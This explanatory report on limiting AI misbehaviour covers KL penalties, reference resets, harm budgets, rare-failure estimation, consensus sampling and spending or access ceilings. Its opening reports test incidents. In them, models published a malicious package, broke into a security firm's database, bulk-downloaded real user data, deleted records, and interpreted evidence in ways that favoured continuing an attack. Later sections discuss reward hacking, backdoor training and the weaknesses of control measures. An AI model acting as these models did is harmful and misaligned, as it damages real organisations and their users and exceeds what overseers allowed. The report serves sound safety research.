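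Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed, then got into a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 mistook a real company for its fictional target, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. Anthropic concluded that the models had been reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that favoured continuing. It found no sign that they had goals beyond their assigned task. Its tests before release had not led it to expect misbehaviour this serious.

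An internal research model stopped its attack when it identified the target as real. But when Anthropic reran the model from points in the same transcript, it kept attacking in most reruns. The original run alone would have given a much too favourable impression of the policy.

These incidents also show how much a measured rate depends on which situations it covers. Anthropic's first scan covered about 141,000 transcripts in which it thought a model might have reached the internet, and found six of the seven runs. That is about one in 23,500, so making such behaviour certain would seem to take 10 nats. But in a simulated version of the Mythos 5 scenario, that model was willing to take a severely harmful action roughly 80 percent of the time, and making that certain would take only 0.2 nats. As in the example of the foreign invoices, a KL limit averaged over all 141,000 situations would hardly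 restrain misbehaviour in the few situations like this one.

The newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 took such actions roughly 30 percent of the time. This improvement supports the argument that attempts can become rarer in later models. But if either model were the reference, a policy that always took the harmful action would still be only 1.2 nats away.

The incidents provide only partial evidence about relative limits. The models had already been through reinforcement learning, so they weren't pretrained references, and Anthropic's assessment doesn't give their KL divergence from one. They had been told to carry out an attack, and they ran without the safeguards that Anthropic adds to its released products. Anthropic thinks the same behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use. Still, the incidents show that current models can sometimes complete such an attack on a real organization in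 a single attempt, so developers can no longer rely on a tiny chance of success to keep the expected harm low on tasks like these.

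## Do current training methods keep to a fixed reference?

Most current methods don't keep to a fixed reference, at least for reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem step by step before answering. Several recipes published since 2025 have no KL penalty. Others keep a very weak one, or replace the reference with a newer version of the model during training. Most still limit how fast the policy changes, but not how far it can move in total.

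### Speed limits and distance limits

Ziegler and colleagues trained GPT-2 on human preferences using a frozen copy of the starting model as the reference. The penalty for drifting from the reference therefore depended on the total change since training began, however gradual.

Trust region policy optimization (TRPO), a reinforcement learning method from 2015, keeps the updated policy within a set KL divergence of the policy that generated the latest batch of training data, rather than of a fixed reference (Chen, Wang and Yan, 2026, *Extreme Region Policy Distillation*). The reason is statistical, since that data is a poor guide to a policy that behaves very differently. The updated policy then generates the next batch, and the full limit applies again, measured from that policy.

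Proximal policy optimization (PPO) is a simpler method with the same purpose. It compares each token's new probability with its probability when the batch was generated, and uses a rule called clipping to give no credit for moving the ratio beyond a set range, often 0.8 to 1.2. *DAPO* (2025), which presents a training recipe from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, gives the example of a token with a probability of 1 percent, which can rise to 1.2 percent before clipping takes effect. But the comparison starts again with each batch, and training runs often last for thousands of batches. If every batch used the full allowance, that token could become certain after 26 batches, and a one-in-a-million token after 76.

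*RL in Name Only?* (2025) drops the KL penalty from its analysis because clipping already keeps the updated policy near the old one. That may be fine for studying performance, but the old policy dates from only a few minutes earlier, so clipping doesn't tie training to a fixed reference as the penalty does. Gao and colleagues noticed that PPO's built-in limit also greatly slows divergence from the initial policy. It seemed to cause less over-optimization than an explicit penalty, though they couldn't explain why. They set the penalty to zero in most of their reinforcement learning experiments.

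### What the published recipes do

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the Chinese developer DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, a reasoning model, directly from a pretrained model. Over 10,400 steps, its accuracy on AIME, a school mathematics contest, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent. The training included a KL penalty, but the researchers replaced the reference with the latest policy every 400 steps, so the run used 26 references. Clipping was also loose in the first reinforcement learning stage of R1, the model that followed, taking effect only after a token had become 11 times as likely.

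*DAPO* drops the penalty on distance from the reference, on the grounds that a reasoning model moves far from its starting point anyway. This is an odd reason from a safety point of view, since the penalty is meant to limit that movement, but *DAPO* aimed to improve mathematical reasoning. *MiMo* (2025), from Xiaomi, reports that removing the penalty improved the model without making training unstable. *Olmo 3* (2025) calls the removal common practice and reports no over-optimization as a result.

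*100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey, reports that when the developers of Skywork-OR1 tested a penalty on divergence from the reference, the penalty pulled the policy back until the divergence was almost zero, and the AIME score stopped improving. The survey also lists two projects, Light-R1 and Logic-RL, that kept the penalty and still made substantial gains.

Later recipes are just as divided. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) varies the penalty's strength by subject. In *Ring-Zero*, Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained a trillion-parameter model, using a frozen reference in the first stage to keep training stable. They removed the penalty in the second stage because it would restrict exploration. *DeepTool* (2026) includes a KL term in its formula but sets the coefficient to zero, while *Mind the Domain Gap* (2026) uses a small coefficient.

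| Recipe | Date | KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| *DeepSeek-R1* | January 2025 | β = 0.001, with a new reference every 400 steps |
| *DAPO* | March 2025 | None |
| *MiMo* | May 2025 | None |
| *Olmo 3* | December 2025 | None |
| *DeepSeek-V3.2* | December 2025 | Varies by subject, weak or absent for mathematics |
| *DeepTool* | May 2026 | β = 0 |
| Tang and colleagues | July 2026 | Frozen reference at first, then none |
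| *Mind the Domain Gap* | November 2026 | β = 0.01 |

This record covers only developers who publish their methods. *DAPO* states that the makers of the leading reasoning models conceal key details, so the most capable systems may be trained differently.

Dropping the penalty is less risky when the score is hard to cheat. *DAPO* and R1-Zero reward correct final answers, which a program can check. DeepSeek avoided learned reward models for reasoning tasks because it had seen policies exploit them in large-scale training. R1's last stage did use a preference-based reward model, but only for the final 400 of 1,700 steps, because longer training with it could lead to reward hacking. *Olmo 3* is a partial exception because about a fifth of the training prompts for its reasoning model were general chat, where another language model scored the responses.

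### How strong are the penalties that remain?

In theory, a coefficient of 0.001 imposes almost no limit. As in the bill-cutting example, the log of the likelihood ratio can be at most the range of the score divided by β. If the reward runs from 0 to 1 and β is 0.001, the best policy under the penalty may make an output up to e^1,000 times as likely as under the reference, or about 10^434. With β at 0.01, the factor is about 10^43. Real training stops well short of these figures for reasons other than the penalty.

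Small penalties can still matter for stability. In *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025), training collapsed easily without a penalty, and a coefficient of 0.0001 was enough to prevent this. *Self-Aligned Reward* (2025), however, found little difference in a model with 1.7 billion parameters, which averaged 53.4 percent on mathematics tests with the penalty and 54.0 percent without it.

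The code may also apply a different penalty from the one in the formula. Computing KL divergence exactly for long texts is impractical, so training programs estimate it from samples. *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) shows that one common way of adding the estimate biases the model's updates, and that unbiased versions performed better in its tests. *DeepSeek-V3.2* corrects the same estimator, which can cause very large updates on tokens that the new policy makes much less likely than the reference does. A developer relying on a KL budget for safety would have to measure the divergence separately, because a penalty in the code doesn't guarantee that the total stays within the budget.

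### Why a fixed reference can stall learning

*A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives a mathematical reason for moving the reference. The paper constructs a simple task on which the starting model has good coverage, meaning it needs at most six tries, on average, to produce the best answer. Training this model with REINFORCE, the basic method that PPO builds on, takes exponentially more steps as the developer asks for a result closer to the best possible.

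Training pushes each answer up or down in proportion to how often the model already gives it. Answers that are common and fairly good can gain so fast that the best answer loses probability to them, even while the average reward rises. Once the best answer has become extremely rare, training barely affects it, and progress stalls for a very long time. Huang and colleagues call this coverage collapse. Best-of-n would have avoided it, because it keeps drawing from the starting model and would find the best answer within a few tries.

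A KL penalty measured from the starting model doesn't help at any strength. A strong penalty keeps the best answer from becoming very unlikely, but it also keeps the final policy well short of optimal. A penalty weak enough to allow a nearly optimal policy has little effect until the best answer has almost no probability.

### How reference resets work

The remedy is to use a strong penalty and keep moving the reference. In each round, the developer trains the policy under the penalty, then makes the result the new reference. Applying the earlier formula for the best policy under a KL penalty t times gives:

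π_t(a) = ρ(a) · exp(t · r(a)/β) / Z

Here ρ is still the original reference. The policy after t rounds is the same one that a single round would produce with a penalty of β/t, so ten rounds with a penalty of β give the same result as one round with a penalty of β/10. But each round is a small, manageable step, and the best answer never becomes less likely from one round to the next.

After t rounds, the average reward is at most β · ln C / t below the maximum, where C is the starting model's coverage. With β = 1 and a model that needs 1,000 tries on average to give a best answer (C = 1,000), the shortfall is at most 0.07 after 100 rounds. Real training carries out each round only approximately, and errors build up. Huang and colleagues prove that if each round is accurate enough, nearly the same bound holds, and for most prompts the policy at every round gives a best answer at least half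 as often as the starting model did.

Small steps can add up. Suppose one output earns a reward of 1, all others earn 0, β is 1, and the original reference produces the rewarded output once in a million tries. After 14 rounds the policy produces it 55 percent of the time, and after 20 rounds 99.8 percent. Each round moves the policy at most about 0.12 nats from its current reference, but the final policy is 13.8 nats from the original.

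Huang and colleagues identify this pattern in the training of DeepSeek and of Moonshot AI's Kimi K1.5 and K2. The Kimi training objective measures changes from the latest policy. They also cite ProRL, a training method whose developers reset the reference because the penalty had come to dominate training and slow it down. Huang and colleagues' full proofs cover a simplified kind of policy that gives single answers, and they leave extending the proofs to agents that work over many steps for later research.

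### What the resets permit

Huang and colleagues' paper is about efficiency and doesn't discuss safety, so the following is an inference from its mathematics. The theorem defines the "best" answer as the one with the highest score. If that score comes from exploiting a flaw in the proxy, resets lead to the exploit as reliably as they would to a good answer.

A cap on the likelihood ratio compounds each time the reference is reset. If each round can make an action up to 100 times as likely as it is under the current reference, five rounds can make it up to 10^10 times as likely as under the original. An action the original would take once in ten billion tries could become certain, even though every round stayed within its limit.

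KL budgets compound even faster, because KL divergence doesn't obey the triangle inequality. The next table shows the highest probability permitted after each round for an event that has a one-in-a-million chance under the original reference.

| Rounds | Likelihood-ratio cap of e (2.7) per round | KL budget of 1 nat per round |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 in a million | 9.5% |
| 2 | 7.4 in a million | 68% |
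| 3 | 20 in a million | 100% |

Making the event certain in one go would take 13.8 nats. With resets, three rounds of 1 nat are enough.

These are upper limits, because a harmful action's probability grows by the full factor only if the score favours the action in every round. Developers can also inspect the policy before each reset, but inspection may give little warning. If an action starts with a probability of one in ten billion and becomes 100 times more likely each round, its probability after three rounds is one in 10,000, so a test of 1,000 runs would probably miss it. After the fourth round it happens 1 percent of the time, and after the fifth it can happen every time.

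One compromise between a fixed reference and a full reset is to use a blend of the starting model and the latest policy as the reference. He, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF*, point out that ordinary PPO training has to stay near both models, and that the region satisfying both constraints shrinks as the two drift apart. They penalize divergence from both and prove that this amounts to using such a blend, with a weight α on the starting model. In a test of helpfulness, a judge model preferred their method's answers to the starting model's 88 percent of the time, compared with 81 percent for standard PPO.

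The blend is attractive for safety because it keeps an anchor. If the scores stay the same and each round permits a factor of up to 100, a full reset lets the total grow without limit. With the blend, the total levels off at 100^(1/α), because each round also pulls the policy part of the way back. That ceiling is 10,000 when α is 0.5, but it rises to 10^20 when α is 0.1, which is too high to constrain the policy much.

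Developers might also be able to get more improvement within the same KL limit. Chen and colleagues found that much of the divergence from aggressive training did not improve performance. They trained a policy aggressively on a fixed batch, then trained the original policy to imitate it under a tight limit on divergence. The second policy performed at least as well and diverged much less. Simply tightening the limit on the first policy lowered its best performance.

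### From one model to the next

The same multiplication can happen across generations of models, because developers often build each model partly from the outputs of an earlier one. For DeepSeek-V3.2, DeepSeek used large amounts of reinforcement learning to train separate specialists in areas such as mathematics and programming, trained a combined model on their outputs, and then gave that model more reinforcement learning. Tang and colleagues returned to their original pretrained model between stages, but trained it on answers written by the first-stage policy. This moves the starting point for the next stage much as a reset would.

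Over several generations, the early references also become less useful as a check. A developer can keep the first model and measure the probability it assigns to the newest model's outputs. But if ordinary good work has drifted by even 0.4 nats per token, a 1,000-token answer is 400 nats from the first model, and a budget large enough to allow it would be too loose to be useful. Each reset makes the reference more capable, so later rounds amplify the behaviour of a system whose harmful attempts are more likely to succeed.

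### Do KL terms explain why language models rarely do bizarre things?

Game-playing systems of the 2010s often found absurd ways to score, such as a boat that circled for points. Language models seem to do this less, and according to one argument, training methods are part of the reason. Over the decades, researchers have increasingly limited how much each update changes the probabilities of actions. A model trained this way should tend to repeat and refine what has already worked, and shouldn't suddenly adopt a strange plan because it predicts the plan will earn a high reward. If so, methods that developers adopted for other reasons also provide some safety. The argument's proponent concedes that limiting changes in outcomes would be ideal, and that limits on actions only approximate this.

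People usually reply that a KL penalty mostly keeps the text fluent. A model whose task is to cut a bill could write a clear plan in the usual style that ends by deleting the backups. Nearly every token would be as likely under the reference as under the new policy, so nearly all of the penalty would come from the one unusual choice. If the reference makes that choice one time in 10,000, always making it adds 9.2 nats of KL divergence. At DeepSeek-R1's coefficient of 0.001, the penalty is about 0.009, compared with a reward of 1 for a successful answer.

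Some evidence supports this reply. *ARMOR* (2026) finds that a KL penalty of ordinary strength does not stop a model from collapsing onto a few shortcuts if the reference already takes them occasionally. At extreme strengths, the penalty resists every change, useful or not, and pulls the model back towards its weaker starting point. In the visual-spatial project, whose researchers considered the penalty crucial, the model sometimes left out its reasoning and gave only an answer. When they began rewarding length, it padded its output with extra empty tags.

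*How to train your model organism* (2026) reports a related result from supervised training, where a model learns from examples instead of rewards. The researchers tried to train models to have a hidden bias that appears only after a trigger. Adding a KL penalty didn't reliably prevent this. For age bias, 3 of 12 training set-ups with the penalty produced the bias, compared with 1 of 12 without it. These numbers are too small to show that the penalty made the bias more likely.

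*Olmo 3* and *MiMo* also did without a fixed-reference penalty and reported no breakdown, which suggests that such a penalty doesn't deserve most of the credit for stable training. A better explanation is probably that models start from human text and then learn from their own outputs, so they can't be rewarded for a plan they never try. Lambert describes experiments in which reinforcement learning ended closer to the original model than supervised training did, for the same success on a new task. This happens without an explicit penalty, so removing the KL term doesn't make a model change in an arbitrary direction. But reinforcement learning tends to find the nearest high-scoring behaviour, and for a capable model with a flawed score, that behaviour may be an exploit.

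## Can the limit be tightened as capability grows?

A developer can tighten a relative limit as the reference improves, but needs to know roughly how much harm the reference does on its own. Once that harm exceeds what the developer will accept, no relative limit is tight enough.

### Deriving the budget

Let C be the reference's expected hidden cost on a task, and let B be the highest expected hidden cost the developer will accept. By Taylor's theorem, a quantilizer's expected cost is at most C/q, so it stays within B if:

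1/q ≤ B/C

A limit set this way is a capability-indexed budget. The table applies it to the three generations of the break-in example, with B set to 0.001 units of harm. The last column gives the factor each reference needs to produce good work every time.

| Generation | Factor permitted, counting break-ins only | Factor permitted, counting accidents too | Factor needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1,000,000 | 10 | 10,000 |
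| Second | 100 | 50 | 100 |
| Third | 0.02 | 0.02 | 2 |

The third generation's factor is below 1, and a factor of 1 already means copying the reference. Even sampling from the reference without any selection does 50 times as much expected harm as the developer will accept. If refusing is harmless, the system could meet the ceiling only by refusing at least 49 of every 50 tasks.

When accidents are counted, none of the three references can do good work every time within this ceiling. The second comes closest, and would barely manage it if B were 0.002. The first needs too much selection, and the third does too much harm even without selection. So at some point a developer may do better to stop upgrading the reference than to keep tightening the limit.

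A KL budget that guaranteed the same ceiling would have to be tiny. The second generation produces a successful break-in, which does 10 units of damage, one time in a million. To stay within the ceiling, the new policy may produce one at most one time in 10,000. By the two-outcome formula, that allows about 0.0004 nats for the whole task, while the quantilizer that meets the same ceiling can diverge from the second generation by up to 4.6 nats.

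B is an absolute ceiling because it caps expected harm itself, not the change from a reference. A developer who uses a capability-indexed budget has already chosen an absolute ceiling, and the relative limit only enforces it. The ceiling also has to account for how widely people use the system. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, point out that a million queries a day, each with a one in a million chance of a harmful answer, produce one harmful answer a day on average. Likewise, a ceiling of 0.001 units of expected harm per task permits 1,000 units a day from a system that does a million tasks daily.

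### Measuring rare failures

The hard part is measuring C, because it can depend almost entirely on rare, severe events. Nearly all of the third generation's expected harm comes from an event with a one in 20,000 chance per task, which a test of 1,000 tasks would miss 95 percent of the time. Any error in the estimate of C causes a corresponding error in the limit.

A test that finds no failures often proves little. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) cites an evaluation in which an OpenAI model showed none of the misbehaviour being tested for in 2,800 runs. By the statistical rule used earlier, this shows only that the rate is below about one in 930. If each failure did 1 unit of harm, C could still be above 0.001, so the developer couldn't justify even copying the model.

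*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* estimates rarer failures by extrapolating from a test's riskiest queries. For each query, the researchers estimate the probability p of a bad answer and convert it to a score, −ln(−ln p). They fit a straight line to the ten highest scores, plotted against how rare such scores are, and extend it to a larger number of queries. Forecasts of the risk from the single worst query were within a factor of ten 72 percent of the time, but the average error was a factor of about 50, so some misses must have been very large. About a third of the forecasts underestimated the risk, which is the dangerous kind of error here. The researchers tested extrapolations of up to a thousandfold, always with test queries of the same kind as the later ones.

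The method is less reliable when real use includes a rare kind of query that the test lacks. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, used it to forecast how likely a model was to begin its reply to a toxic prompt with an offensive word. The forecasts were too low for all eleven models tested. In one case, chosen to illustrate a large error, the forecast was about 60 times too low. They suggest training the model so that its worst failures follow the line. In a game where a model had to keep a password secret, this training cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60. A developer could perhaps prepare a reference policy in this way, though the main tests so far are toy problems.

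Another approach is to make the failure more common, measure it, and correct for the change. Angell and colleagues add a vector to a model's internal activations so that it gives harmful answers more often. They then weight each sampled answer by the ratio of its probability under the original model to its probability under the altered one. This technique, called importance sampling, needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than counting failures directly. With 500 samples, they could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000.

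Their results also show how sensitive C is to the exact situation. They asked the language model Grok-3 to reword harmful requests without trying to trick anyone. For a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the estimated chance that Microsoft's Phi-4 would give a harmful answer rose from about one in a million with the original wording to 19 percent with the worst of 25 rewordings. A budget based on the original wording would be far too loose for that rewording.

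Reichherzer and colleagues compare a model before and after safety training. They reverse the training's effect on its token probabilities and keep going past the model from before safety training until failures are common. They use the failures sampled there to estimate how quickly the rate should fall on the way back to the safe model. With about 1,000 labelled outputs per measurement, 37 of their 41 estimates were within a factor of three of direct counts, for rates as low as a few in 100,000. Pernice and Aranguri use a similar method in *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*.

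Accuracy within a factor of three is enough to help set a likelihood-ratio cap. But all 41 estimates concern short pieces of code written by one 8-billion-parameter model, and the amplified model doesn't always fail in the same ways as the original. On one task, none of the faulty programs found by direct counting appeared among the amplified failures. Importance sampling then gave estimates more than 60 times too low, although the extrapolation was only 31 percent too high.

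These methods require access to a model's internals or its token probabilities. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) presents a method that needs only the model's answers. Its estimates agreed closely with direct counts where both were possible, but the researchers did not validate the method for much rarer behaviour.

All of these methods estimate how often a model does something that a judge can recognize as bad. To calculate C, the developer must also estimate how often those attempts would succeed and how much damage they would do. The developer can set a fixed relative limit without any of these estimates.

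### Setting the cap from a safe policy's record

Conformal policy control, the method from Prinster and colleagues described earlier, reweights the recorded actions of a safe policy and loosens a cap on the likelihood ratio until the estimated risk reaches the user's tolerance. The safe policy must already meet that tolerance.

For a trial cap β, the method limits the new policy's probability for each action to at most β times the safe policy's, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. A very small β returns the safe policy, and a very large one leaves the new policy unchanged. As a safety margin, the risk estimate includes one imaginary action with the largest possible weight and the worst possible loss. To act, the system draws actions from one of the two policies and rejects some at random, so that the accepted ones follow the capped policy.

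Suppose that 5 of an administrator's 1,000 recorded actions broke a rule, and the user tolerates a 10 percent risk. If the capped policy makes rule-breaking w times as likely, and w is also the largest weight, the estimated risk is about (5w + w)/(1,000 + w). This reaches 10 percent when w is about 17. Without the imaginary action, w could be as high as 20.

Prinster and colleagues prove that the capped policy's average loss is at most the tolerance plus an extra term. The extra term is small if replacing one record would hardly change the chosen cap, and it grows with the worst possible loss. The proof assumes exact weights, which are impractical to compute, so the working version approximates them. The guarantee also covers only the average over situations, and a change in the mix can break it.

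In one set of experiments, a system chose which data to learn from while avoiding records researchers had marked off limits. On three datasets, the method kept violations to the chosen 20 percent while prediction errors fell. In a simulated molecule design task, a model with 14 million parameters proposed sequences. Without a cap, more than 80 percent of its proposals were soon infeasible. Tolerances above 60 percent gave the best results. The medical experiment used a companion method that filtered false claims out of answers, so it isn't evidence about likelihood-ratio caps.

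These tolerances are reasonable for wasted laboratory trials, but far too high for serious harm. The formula gives the amount of data a stricter standard would require. Suppose the worst possible loss is 1,000 units, the tolerance is 0.001 units, and the safe policy has n records, all without harm. The weighted average is then 1,000w/(n + w). Even copying the safe policy (w = 1) meets the tolerance only with about a million records, and w = 100 requires about 100 million.

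So if the user has included a catastrophe in the worst possible loss, the method will mostly stay with the safe policy. But the method can loosen the cap as though a catastrophe were impossible if nobody has thought of it, because neither the records nor the safety margin will include it.

### Keeping an older reference

A developer could instead keep measuring departures from an older, weaker model, whose harmful plans rarely work. As with repeated reference resets, the difficulty is how far the newer model's ordinary work has drifted from the older model's. *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* (Kishino, Takase and colleagues, 2025) estimates the divergence between many pairs of models, using 10,000 texts averaging 972 bytes, or roughly 160 words. The last column converts the paper's figures to nats for a text of that length.

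| Models compared | Bits per byte | Nats per text |
|---|---|---|
| Same small model, trained from different random starting points | about 0.1 | about 67 |
| Pythia models of different sizes | 0.15 to 1.7 | about 100 to 1,150 |
| Before and after fine-tuning (median) | 0.40 | about 270 |
| Random pairs from all model types (median) | 2.2 | about 1,480 |

Even the same small model, retrained from a different random starting point, would exceed a 10-nat KL budget several times over on a single short text. The estimates come from existing texts rather than the models' own outputs, and most of this divergence is presumably harmless variation in wording. But a KL budget counts all divergence equally, so a budget large enough for the newer model to write normally would be far too loose.

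With a tight budget, the system mostly selects from what the older model would have written, so the developer again faces the first generation's problem of needing too much selection.

The developer could keep differences in wording from counting toward the limit by grouping outputs according to what they do. For example, all the ways of writing a command to shut down an idle machine would count as one action. The newer model could then word its outputs freely while staying close to the older one in what it does. But someone has to choose the groups, and if "tidy up storage" includes both compressing files and deleting the backups, the limit no longer restrains the model from switching from one to the other.

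### Requiring several models to agree

*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* replaces the single reference with a group of k models. The developer believes at least s of them are safe but doesn't know which. In each round, the system draws an answer and accepts it with a probability equal to the average of the s lowest probabilities the models give that answer, divided by the average of all k. If the system accepts no answer in R rounds, it abstains.

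Suppose one of three models would delete the backups half the time, while the other two would each do so one time in a million. With s = 2, the system draws the deletion in about one round in six, but accepts about six in a million of those draws. The overall chance of deletion is therefore one in a million per round, the same as it would be without the bad model.

The system's risk is at most R times the average risk of the safest s models, where R is the number of rounds. This holds for any definition of harm, so nobody has to list the harms in advance. A higher R means fewer abstentions but a looser bound. If two safe models out of three overlap by 20 percent, the chance of abstaining is at most 0.9 to the power R. Getting that chance below 1 percent takes 44 rounds, which permits up to 44 times the safe models' average risk.

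The researchers tested this on images. One of three sources invisibly embedded a made-up credit card number in its pictures. Over 30 prompts, the system never returned a picture with a hidden number. It abstained 37 percent of the time with one round and never with four. This was an easy case, because the two honest sources were the same model and overlapped completely.

For long answers from different language models, the overlap may be so small that the system nearly always abstains, as the divergences that Kishino and colleagues found also suggest. The method is better suited to short answers with few possible forms, such as "yes" or "no", or a chemical formula.

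It also fails if too few of the models are safe. Someone who secretly trains one model to misbehave on a particular prompt would have to do the same to others to get past the check. But some attacks on safety training work on many models at once, and models may share ordinary flaws too. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that when two models both get a question wrong, they are more likely to give the same wrong answer if they are accurate or come from the same developer. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also finds that models' mistakes become more alike as capability rises. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. These studies measure ordinary mistakes, so it is a guess that dangerous behaviour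 follows the same pattern, but they give some reason to doubt that a group of leading models provides several independent checks.

The bound on risk is also a relative limit, with R in place of 1/q and the safest models as the reference. If every model in the group resembles the third generation, each with an expected harm of 0.05 units, a single round could still do 50 times the harm that B allows. The actual harm would be lower if the models assigned high probability to different harmful plans, since each plan would then have little probability under the other models. Adding enough first-generation models would lower the bound, but those models would rarely write the answers that make the third generation useful, so the system would usually abstain.

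## Can ceilings on money, computing, time and access replace relative limits?

These ceilings mostly cannot replace relative limits by themselves. A ceiling on money, computing or time does not depend on the reference policy, but a better model gets more done within it, so developers would have to keep lowering it. Restrictions on access loosen much less as models improve, and they work well with a likelihood-ratio cap.

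Relative limits constrain how often an AI attempts something harmful, while ceilings on money, computing, time and access mainly constrain how likely an attempt is to succeed and how much damage it does.

### What each ceiling rules out

| Ceiling on | What it rules out under any reference policy | How a better model gets more out of it |
|---|---|---|
| Spending | Purchases, hired help and rented computing above the sum | More work per dollar |
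| Computing | Very large searches or training runs on the firm's machines | More work per operation |
| Running time | Anything the system would have to do itself after the deadline | Faster work, and programs that keep running afterwards |
| Number of copies | Plans that need more copies at once | More work per copy |
| Permissions | Deleting backups from an account without the right to delete them | Finding a software flaw, or persuading someone who has the permission |
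| Network access | Sending commands or data directly to outside systems | Finding another route, such as a permitted service |

These ceilings are easier to state and audit than limits on effects because nobody has to predict what an action will lead to. The firm can give its bill-cutting system a prepaid card with 100 dollars on it, which stops working when the money runs out. An engineer can check a network limit by trying to connect to an outside address before the task starts. This check is necessary because a configuration error can remove a limit that the prompts describe, as happened in the 2026 security tests.

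Ceilings also need enforcement by something other than the system they restrict. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes using up to 64 copies of Anthropic's Claude at once to translate Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, into Rust. The copies soon began undoing one another's unfinished work, so Sumner had the instructions changed to forbid the commands responsible. Later, some of Bun's own tests started about 10,000 processes or wrote gigabytes to disk. Sumner decided that instructions weren't enough to contain these tests and had the operating system cap their memory and processor use. The machine still ran out of disk space and crashed several times, because those caps didn't limit disk use.

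### How much more does a fixed sum buy each year?

*The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given level of AI performance has fallen about 47 percent a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year, across five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75 percent on GPQA Diamond, a test of PhD-level science, for about $0.30 a question. According to Epoch AI figures quoted in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* (Tabarrok, 2026), the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna reached about the same score by mid-2026 for $0.0004 a question.

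Other estimates are lower. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) puts the annual fall at five- to tenfold, using data up to November 2025. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) also gives this range, as a very rough figure. It warns that the trend may slow, and that small models trained to imitate larger ones tend to do better on benchmarks than in general use.

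The strongest counter-evidence comes from *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026), which compares several ways of measuring prices. The price of using the same model fell by only about 10 percent a year, while quality-adjusted prices roughly halved each year. The price of a completed task stopped falling because reasoning models' token use grew faster than token prices fell.

The table shows what a 100-dollar ceiling would buy after two years at each rate, in terms of what the money buys today.

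| Measure | Annual rise in what a fixed sum buys | What $100 buys after two years |
|---|---|---|
| Zhu, per completed task | none | $100 |
| Zhu, same model | 1.1 times | $122 |
| Zhu, adjusted for quality | 2.1 times | $430 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 5 to 10 times | $2,500 to $10,000 |
| Roodman | 13 times | $16,900 |

These figures conflict less than they seem to. Zhu's per-task figure reflects what buyers pay as they move to models that reason for longer, while Roodman looks for the cheapest way to reach a fixed score. The cheapest way matters more for safety, because a system trying to do as much as possible within a spending ceiling would look for it too. Zhu's figure for a single model suggests that the ceiling hardly loosens while the developer keeps the same model. Most of the loosening comes with an upgrade, so that is the time to reset the ceiling.

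A single index wouldn't fit every task, though. Gundlach and colleagues found that prices fell about 31-fold a year for the highest range of GPQA scores but only 1.7-fold for the lowest. If harmful work follows the same pattern, a fixed spending limit would loosen fastest for the work that takes the most ability. Applying the pattern to harmful work is a guess, because none of these studies measured the price of doing damage.

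Cheaper outputs also allow more selection. If each draw costs $0.30, $100 buys best-of-333 sampling, which is at most 4.8 nats from the reference. At $0.0004 a draw, it buys best-of-250,000 sampling, which is up to 11.4 nats away. A developer who relied on cost to limit the number of draws would have lost 6.6 nats of protection in about 18 months without changing any rule.

### Two large rewrites

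Software projects show more concretely what can be done with a given amount of money or time. Sumner's team translated about 535,000 lines of code in 11 days, for about $165,000 at list prices. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year, and says the team would never have spent that year on it.

GitHub rewrote the software that runs its Copilot coding agent, producing over 800,000 lines of code in about three and a half months. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) reports that the rewrite cost about $120,000 in tokens and took three weeks of one engineer's time. That engineer, Stephen Toub, estimated that the same work would have taken a whole team a year or two before agents. In *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* (2026), Toub describes a rewrite of that size as previously unaffordable.

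Effect per hour seems to have risen more than effect per dollar in the Bun project. The agents finished about 33 times as fast as three engineers would have, but the engineers would have cost only about 3.6 times as much, assuming $200,000 a year each. Most of the speed came from running many copies at once. Sixty-four copies working for 11 days did at most 704 days of work by a single copy, compared with about 1,100 calendar days for the three engineers combined. An 11-day ceiling would therefore have hardly restricted the 64 copies, though it would have severely restricted a single copy.

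The dollar advantage may grow quickly. If prices fall by a factor of 5 to 13 in a year, the same port would cost $13,000 to $33,000. A $50,000 ceiling that would have blocked the port in 2026 would then allow it in 2027.

Both comparisons with human work are estimates by the engineers who led the projects, and Sumner works for Anthropic. The tasks also suited agents unusually well, because the old program served as a specification and Bun's test suite made more than a million checks. A fixed sum probably buys less on a task where mistakes are harder to detect.

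### Which ceilings need indexing?

Spending ceilings most need indexing to falling prices. If prices fell 13-fold a year, a $100 ceiling would have to drop to $7.70 after one year and 59 cents after two to keep the same buying power. Ordinary tasks would get cheaper as well, so the system could still do everything it did at the start, but little more. That would be a serious drawback for a firm that upgrades its model to get harder work done. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the best available model on their benchmarks rose between three- and 18-fold a year. If a ceiling just covered the best model today and indexing lowered it five- to tenfold over a year, it would end up between 15 and 180 times too low for the new best model.

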